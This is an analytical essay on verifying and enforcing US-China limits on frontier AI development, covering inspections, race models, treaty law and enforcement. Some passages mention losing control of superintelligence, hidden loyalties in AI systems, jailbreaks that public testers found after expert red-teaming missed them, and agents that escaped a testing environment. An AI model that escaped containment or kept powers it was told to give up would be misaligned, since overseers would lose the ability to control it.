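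During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easier to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, but it later decided it couldn't accept such inspections itself, so the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much less access. Inspectors used a detector to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the detector measured neutrons from the warheads, so inspectors didn't have to see the missile's design.

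The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in very important cases, though it didn't necessarily cause all that spending. In the Soviet example, the trade-off also became milder partly because different people were judging it, as Gorbachev's government decided that the generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections.

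### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the trade-off is manageable for superintelligence. They start from two beliefs that lead people to favour a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They derive three dangers from these beliefs. Rivals might attack the project before it finished. The builder might lose control of a system able to defeat any army. If the builder kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own country's democracy.

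They conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, which is the stag hunt described earlier. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and p + 1 from racing. It should therefore hold back once p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give it enough confidence.

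This result depends on the low value of racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need 50% trust to hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, the value of mutual restraint, no amount of trust would be enough. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government races rationally. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad.

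That example includes only one of the three dangers. If the American government also saw a 10% chance of war and a 10% chance of losing its democracy, racing would carry a 27% risk (1 − 0.9³) of at least one of the three, which is worse than the 20% risk from restraint. An inspection system that lowered the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5% would make restraint better even in the original example.

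The beliefs that motivate a race therefore make it more dangerous, but they don't always make it self-defeating. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in capability, which would make control harder, but they decline to estimate the chance of losing control. A leader could accept their argument and still put that chance at 2%. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want security rather than dominance. A leader who expected to control the superintelligence personally might not regard the concentration of power as a danger.

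### Is AI something that states can count and cap?

Katzke and Futerman base their treatment of the trade-off on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which considers how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect arms control. Agreements are easiest when inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses and the technology is not spread throughout the economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would depend on a system that didn't yet exist. They add that training across many small sites, or much better algorithms, could change this.

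Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject the whole approach in a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapon to count and cap. The same model can draft a legal document in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to cheat while American courts make American companies comply. They would instead restrict China's access to chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people, and have the United States develop AI as fast as possible. (They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing the argument about counting.)

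Their objection is strong against an agreement on everything AI may be used for. It is weaker against a limit on large training runs, because inspectors would count chips and measure computing power, not look for legal documents or phishing emails. Dodge and Hochberg say computing power does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet their policy requires the United States to track chips, including those already sold. They cite a 2025 fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips as evidence of poor enforcement. Smuggling would weaken a treaty too, but inspectors working with the host country's permission would have more information than customs officers trying to catch smugglers from outside.

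The danger of unequal compliance is also a reason to want inspections. During the Cold War, the United States favoured inspections that the Soviet Union resisted, because it thought its open society put it at a disadvantage when Soviet officials could learn a lot from newspapers. With AI, equal access could benefit the two sides in different ways. American inspectors might learn more about whether China was complying, while Chinese inspectors might learn more about how to build better AI. The United States would then have good reason to insist on better protection for technical secrets.

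### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Information can also do harm even if no one steals an AI model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level.

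A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is their enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. Their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival is close behind and cuts its safety to the gap between them, 0.2. The chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.5, public information would make the race safer, because the leader would choose complete safety instead of the 5% risk it would accept if each team knew only its own capability.

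The table gives the average risk for two teams over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A large µ means that skill matters much more than taking risks. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when µ is above a threshold, which is 1 when enmity is at its maximum and about 1.7 when enmity is 0.5. Below the threshold, public knowledge is safer. Complete ignorance is never worse than either, but teams are unlikely to stay ignorant of their own progress.

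The model leaves out agreements, inspections and attacks, all of which matter to governments. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can damage the trust needed for an agreement. The model also gives every team the same enmity and treats information as either perfect or absent. In a real race, a government might overestimate its rival and take risks it would have avoided with better information. Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

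The original model also leaves no room for luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) made a higher score improve a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They used a number, m, for how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20. They found that public information is safer than private information unless small leads are highly decisive, as many people expect them to be in a race to superintelligence.

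States can reduce this danger by revealing whether they are complying but not how capable their best models are. An inspector could confirm that neither side had exceeded a training limit, without telling either government who was ahead.

### What an inspection could leak

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Possible protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Use the model without having to train it | The weights stay on site, and inspectors receive only hashes and test results | A spy or a compromised device could copy them |
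| Algorithms | Build similar AI with fewer chips | Trusted machines check the code, so inspectors don't read it | Inspectors could infer some methods from the equipment and how it is used |
| Military uses | Learn about weapons and war plans | Armed forces run ordinary military AI at separate sites | A state could hide forbidden training there |
| Location and layout of sites | Plan sabotage or a missile strike | Inspectors follow agreed routes past covered equipment | Satellites can already find large sites |

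Under managed access, the host controls how inspectors move through a sensitive site. It may cover equipment, take their phones and escort them everywhere. If it refuses to show them something, it must offer another way to answer their question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping a model's weights at a few monitored locations, secured even against the developer. This would make theft harder, but would leave fewer targets for a rival that relied on MAIM's threats of sabotage.

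Both sides also need to trust the inspection equipment. The host fears it contains a transmitter, and the inspectors fear the host has altered it to hide cheating. The two sides could design it together and build ten identical copies. The inspectors would choose one at random to use, and each side would take some of the others apart. If the host had altered a single copy, the inspectors would have a one in ten chance of choosing it.

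Checking both countries' data on machines at a neutral site would keep inspectors out of the most sensitive buildings, but spies could try to get into the site. They could also infiltrate a neutral organisation, as happened with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, technical staff who leak information could face criminal penalties. But the treaty would also give the inspection results, registers and monitoring data to separate American and Chinese verification teams, so secrecy rules for the staff would not keep this information from the rival government.

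### Devices that answer only yes or no

Researchers on nuclear disarmament have worked on a very similar problem. Before a state dismantles a warhead, inspectors want to know that it is real, but measuring the plutonium inside could reveal the design. An information barrier is a layer of electronics or software that hides the detector's measurements from the inspectors and shows only whether the object passed (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017). For example, a green light might mean that the object contained more than an agreed amount of plutonium of the right type.

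Britain and Norway tested this method together. According to the UK government, in their first two exercises a fictional nuclear-armed state invited a state without nuclear weapons to watch it dismantle a class of warhead. The countries swapped their real roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain sent the inspectors. This reduced the risk that Norwegians would learn how to make a bomb. In June 2009 the inspectors visited a mock dismantlement plant in Norway and tried two jointly designed information barriers. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) called this the first field test of the equipment.

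The exercise showed that a state with nuclear weapons and one without could design such equipment together and use it in a realistic inspection. It did not test the equipment on a real warhead, and Britain and Norway are allies. A green light shows only that an object has the agreed properties, so inspectors still need seals and continuous records to know that it came from a missile and that nobody swapped it on the way.

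Confidence can be fragile even between close allies. The United States and Britain held their own dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily events could disrupt participants' confidence in the process. From 1996 to 2002, the United States also worked with Russia and the IAEA on how to verify material from weapons behind information barriers, but the work ended without an agreement to use the barriers.

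An information barrier still measures the secret, so someone could break into it. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experiment that avoided this, using a proposal by Glaser, Barak and Goldston for comparing an object with a warhead that inspectors already accept as real. Suppose neutrons passing through one part of the real warhead would add 600 counts to a detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 400 counts, and preloads the others so that an identical object would bring every total to 1,000. The inspectors then see a uniform result that reveals nothing about the design. A fake would leave some totals too high or too low. The inspectors decide at random which preloaded detectors to use on which object, so the host can't adjust them to suit a fake.

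For AI, a trusted machine could examine a company's records and report only whether any training run had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The parties would have to fix the question in advance, because an inspector who could change the limit after each answer could work out the size of the largest run. Ten yes-or-no answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of the possible range.

The comparison with warheads also has limits. Any competent physicist can measure the radiation from plutonium, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that there is no equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. A device could therefore enforce a limit on computing much more reliably than a ban on dangerous AI. The device would also need complete records, which require the checks on data centres' work described earlier.

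### Telling other governments or telling everyone

Governments can exchange more detail in confidence than companies could safely publish. A confidential register could include the location of every computing cluster, for example, but publishing those locations would help terrorists as well as rival armed forces. However, the public and other nuclear-armed states can't check a secret exchange. If the United States and China shared evidence of their compliance only with each other, Russia would have to trust two rivals that might both benefit from deceiving it.

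Public disclosure by developers reaches all these people without a treaty. The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of requiring companies to publish every frontier model, its training compute or its test results. Disclosure can also warn people about new dangers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's AI to carry out 80–90% of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. In April 2026, it said Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including one that was 27 years old. These reports gave potential victims a chance to prepare, but they also showed foreign governments what American AI could do.

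A company can choose what to publish, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has left something out. Disclosure is most valuable when someone with access can check it, as METR did at Anthropic, although Anthropic still redacted the most important evidence. Publishing progress on an unreleased model is also risky because, as Armstrong and colleagues describe, a rival that learns it is only slightly behind may cut its safety work.

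Governments could also share useful discoveries instead of secrets about the dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leading state shares other technical knowledge and the lagging state agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both states gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the prize is very large, whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is, so it might not suit every stage of a race to superintelligence.

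A reasonable first arrangement would have developers publish incident reports and the safety tests of released models, and governments exchange chip registers in confidence. Machines that both sides trust would check weights, code and military records and report only whether the work stayed within the agreed limits. The two governments could publish those results and let specialists from other nuclear-armed states examine the equipment. If inspectors keep asking how a model works when the agreement limits only how much computing went into it, their government is probably using the inspections to catch up.

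## Responding to violations and deciding when to go ahead

Inspectors can report that a state has exceeded a limit, but governments decide how to respond. Their promises and threats will be more credible if the agreement also binds later governments, which depends partly on how each state joins.

### Bringing an agreement into force

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, eight months after the US and Russian presidents signed it. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

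A president can bypass the Senate by making an executive agreement. It can take effect at once, but the next president can drop it just as quickly. In March 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating with Iran, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew from the Iran deal in May 2018. Congress can also approve an agreement by a simple majority in each house, as it did in 1972 for a freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers.

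Senate consent to a treaty does not stop a later president from withdrawing. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Consent is more useful as a signal of commitment, because it is hard to win. A president who gets 67 votes usually has support in both parties, so the agreement is more likely to survive a change of government.

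In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and in Russia both houses of parliament pass a law for the president to sign. Neither body is likely to oppose its leader today, so ratification would be quick, but other states would learn little from it. Russia's parliament was more independent in the 1990s. The US and Russian presidents signed START II in January 1993, but the parliament held it up until April 2000, and the treaty never took effect. In 2023 the parliament took only about two weeks to withdraw Russia's ratification of the nuclear test ban.

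The test ban also shows the danger of requiring too many ratifications. It needs 44 named states to ratify it, and after 30 years it is still not in force. Domestic legislation can add further delay. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that applied it to American companies. An AI agreement should probably take effect as soon as the United States and China have ratified it. They could register chips and practise inspections under an executive agreement while the Senate considered binding limits.

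### From suspicion to judgement

If American intelligence agencies found signs of a hidden cluster in China, the case would go through five steps under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed | How a state could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Any party, using its own intelligence or inspectors' reports | None set | It can't, but it can dispute evidence that the accuser won't publish |
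| Demand for an explanation | Any party | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to answer | It can give an empty answer |
| Challenge inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision | The United States or China can veto it, and any host can reject proposed inspectors |
| Judgement | The Executive Council | None set | The United States or China can veto it |
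| Response | The council, or a party acting alone | None set | The United States or China can veto the council's measures, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto UN sanctions |

The technical body would keep lists of inspectors both sides had approved in advance, which should prevent some delays. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force.

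Britain, France and Russia would have no vote on the council at first, but they could still use their UN vetoes to protect a violator. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes, the IAEA reports violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN Security Council can then impose sanctions. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states with a veto can shield themselves and their allies. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

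The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website avoids the veto by letting its larger council rule on violations by majority vote, but China or the United States could ignore rulings against them.

The 2015 Iran deal handled the veto differently. Any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but doing so would bring the sanctions back. An AI agreement could use the same method for chip exports or shared computing power, so that an accused state would lose these benefits unless the others voted to continue them.

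If nobody obstructed them, inspectors could reach the suspected site about six days after the demand for an explanation. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 29 days for a run at the treaty's limit, or 12 on Scher and colleagues' more pessimistic assumptions. The council could therefore have from a few days to three weeks to judge the case and respond, or less if the run had started before the accuser noticed it. Switching off the suspected chips as soon as a party made a formal accusation would give the council more time. A false accusation would then cost the chips' owner some income, so the parties might limit how many accusations each could make in a year.

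### How long enforcement has taken

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Russia began testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008, and by the end of 2011 American officials suspected that it broke the treaty. They raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither government could demand to examine the missile. Russia had deployed it by early 2017. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. Russia kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

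In mid-1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two more sites, and in March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea left the treaty with a day's notice, claiming it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993. China opposed even a Security Council statement condemning the move. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

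The IAEA formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, three years after an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear sites. UN sanctions followed in December 2006. Under a deal reached in July 2015, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, which lengthened the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could get into a suspicious site within 24 days, even if Iran objected. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying when Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Iran openly began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

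| Case | First suspicion or breach | Outcome | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Late 2011 | The treaty ended in August 2019, and Russia kept the missile | Over 7 years |
| North Korea | Mid-1992 | Nuclear test in October 2006 | 14 years |
| Iran before the deal | August 2002 | Agreement in July 2015 | 13 years |
| Iran after the US withdrawal | July 2019 | Air strikes in June 2025 | 6 years |

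The quickest formal finding of a violation, which was against North Korea, took about nine months. In that time, a secret AI project could finish the 29-day training run nine times, or the larger 145-day run once with four months left.

But governments had little reason to hurry in these cases. American generals did not think one more Russian missile would decide a war, and a nuclear programme usually gives diplomats years to negotiate. Leaders can act quickly when they see an immediate danger. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy saw photographs of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962, and Khrushchev agreed to remove them on 28 October. An AI agreement would need a similarly fast response, but one that leaders do not have to improvise.

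### Force against a nuclear-armed state

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft lets any party with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence take "protective actions". These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the party would first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to announce what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack later, but the United States or China could veto a ruling against its own action.

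One objection is that a nuclear-armed state would not believe a threat of air strikes, because it could answer them with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran and Iraq as precedents for sabotage and bombing, but neither country had nuclear weapons. They also mention North Korea, which was sanctioned after its nuclear test and kept its weapons. The promise not to retaliate adds little, since a government that had broken the treaty's main promise would probably break this one too.

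Scher and colleagues answer that leaders who understand the danger of superintelligence will be willing to use limited force against it, and that an explicit threat makes miscalculation less likely. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably enforce restraint on others.

A threat to strike a rival's project is more convincing if the leader making it thinks the project is very dangerous. Suppose a leader believes that the project has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that a strike has a 60% chance of stopping it. The strike would then reduce the risk by 30 percentage points, to 20%, and would be worthwhile if it added less than 30 points of risk from a nuclear war that the leader considered equally bad. If the leader put the danger at only 5%, the strike would have to add less than three points. A state planning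 to cheat would have to guess how dangerous the other side's leader thinks its project is.

The Cuban missile crisis offers some support for this view. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or higher, yet he still blockaded Cuba. But he did not bomb the Soviet Union, and he secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. A threat to block chip shipments or disrupt a data centre's power supply would probably be more believable than a threat to launch missiles at Chinese or American soil, especially if the offender could expect something in return for stopping.

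Parties could also agree on penalties in advance. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's AI clusters, and chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. Such a switch would be much less dangerous than bombing, but a hacker or a hostile government might use it without cause, and it would not affect hidden chips that weren't fitted with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes three other ways for the United States to make its promises believable. It could place valuable assets with third parties and forfeit them if it broke its word, build weapons that cannot carry out a first strike, or arrange for some of its assets to lock or self-destruct if it launched one. According to the paper, the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of these today.

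### Leaving the agreement, or refusing to join

Under Article XV, a party can leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards, it could still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

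Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond those they readily found in earlier treaties. An American president who wanted to leave would have to dismantle most of the country's AI industry first. Senators would be reluctant to accept that, and a president determined to race would probably ignore it. The condition would be easier to impose on a country that depended on imported chips.

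Finke suggests four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long. If a state outside the agreement began to catch up, the parties could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. A departing state could finish the 29-day run within either notice period, and the 145-day run within 12 months. The agreement should therefore require a departing state to switch off its large clusters on the day it gives notice, with inspectors staying to confirm that it has done so.

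The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes rewards and penalties to deal with states that refuse to join. Members would get supervised access to computing power, and poorer countries would get technical help and pay less towards monitoring. Outsiders would be unable to buy AI chips or sell AI services to members, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out. Members would also forbid their citizens from helping banned projects abroad, so that researchers could not escape the rules by moving.

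This could work well against a country with few chips, such as Pakistan, and probably against Russia for some years. But the team accepts that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Other governments might then break the agreement and start racing too, because they could not be sure that sabotage would work. *The Closing Window* adds that if more countries develop advanced AI, the United States and China may no longer be able to build an agreement simply by bringing in their allies.

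### Deciding when to lift the limits

A permanent halt would prevent a safe superintelligence as well as a dangerous one. Finke reviewed the main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set conditions for ending because it had succeeded. States may hesitate to accept limits on AI if nobody can tell them what would end those limits.

Scher and colleagues suggest four possible conditions for going ahead: a field of alignment research that has solved relevant problems for years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Finke compares these and other tests by whether they measure the real danger, whether everyone could agree that a system had passed, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent.

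| Proposed test | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute that it has arrived | The danger may be no smaller |
| Few AI incidents | Governments can count them | Today's AI may be safe when its successors are not, and someone could stage incidents to keep the limits |
| Experts judge that development is safe | They can consider all the evidence | Governments may disagree with the experts, or appoint loyal ones |
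| A system resists determined attacks | Outsiders can repeat the test | Testers may miss an attack that somebody else finds later |
| Researchers can explain a system's output completely | It could reveal hidden goals | Nobody has agreed on what a complete explanation is |
| Mathematical proof of safety | It could rule out some failures entirely | Many developers consider it infeasible for advanced AI |
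| A joint project is ready to start | It reduces the pressure to race | A state whose participation is essential can hold up the others |

One experiment shows why passing a test is not enough. According to Finke, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none of them got it to do so on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a superintelligence failed after release, its developers might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

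Finke recommends five-year limits, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, misuse and damage to society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the limits for another two years or end them. A party that wanted to race could therefore refuse an extension and wait for the limits to expire. Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue until both council members agree to change them. This is safer, but it lets the country that is behind delay until it catches up.

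A good compromise would be to keep the limits in force by default but require a decision on them every few years. American and Chinese laboratories would each repeat the safety tests, and specialists from the other nuclear-armed states could watch. Russia would need more than observer status, since the decision could end its nuclear deterrent. It would probably want a veto over the last step, or guarantees about its nuclear forces that it could check.

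### The temptation at the last stage

Successful safety research could make the agreement harder to keep. In the earlier game, each state's payoff was 4 for mutual restraint, 5 for succeeding alone and −5 for losing control. As the chance of losing control falls, racing alone becomes more attractive.

| Chance of losing control | Value of racing alone | Trust needed with a 25% chance of detection | Trust needed with an 80% chance of detection |
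|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 33% | 7% |
| 10% | 4 | 50% | 8% |
| 2% | 4.8 | 83% | 8% |

With poor verification, a discovery that made superintelligence much safer could persuade both governments to cheat. Good verification almost removes this effect, so inspectors should stay until the end instead of leaving once the technical problem appears to be solved. A known end date is also risky, because companies could use the preceding months to stockpile chips and recruit researchers.

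A simultaneous start would favour whichever country had more computing power. A country with ten times as much as another could complete the same training run in a tenth of the time. The parties could give each country the same amount of computing power for the final stage, but the United States would then lose its largest advantage. A joint project would avoid the race, but it would have all the problems with votes, security and hidden loyalties described earlier.

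They could also raise the limit gradually and test each new generation of models before the next increase. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in threefold steps would take seven increases, or three and a half years at one every six months. The tests would reveal some dangers before the models became too powerful to contain. The states would still be tempted to skip the remaining steps, most strongly just before the last one.

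### A treaty enforced by AI

In one of the multipolar stories, a stand-off ends with a treaty that AI systems enforce. The attraction is that a machine could disable a violator's chips within minutes, without a vote, and a new president could not tell it to ignore the treaty. It might therefore solve the commitment problem that Fearon described. But before they gave a machine such power, the parties would need strong evidence that:

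- no state had given it a hidden loyalty
- it would interpret the treaty as they intended, even in situations they had not foreseen
- it could detect cheating by AI systems as capable as itself
- no state could alter it or switch it off alone
- it would give up its powers if the parties jointly told it to.

Current methods are far from providing this evidence. Testers can still miss a hidden loyalty, and in 2026 OpenAI failed to keep its agents inside a testing environment.

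Mathematical proofs would be more convincing. Finke describes a research programme that would extract understandable algorithms from a model's weights and then prove that they meet stated requirements. Programmers have done something similar for much simpler software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. A large AI model contains hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody has precisely specified what it would mean for a model not to favour China.

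An AI able to overpower any state that broke the treaty would itself have something like a decisive strategic advantage. The parties couldn't safely build it until they knew how to control a very powerful system, so they can't use it to avoid solving that problem.

More limited systems could help sooner. The United States and China could each train a program to search chip registers and data-centre records for signs of cheating. If either program could trigger an inspection, neither state could hide a violation by corrupting its own program, and a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary visit. If sanctions required both programs to find a violation, neither state could use its program to frame the other, but each could use it to block sanctions against itself. This would recreate the veto, so people would still have to make the final judgement.
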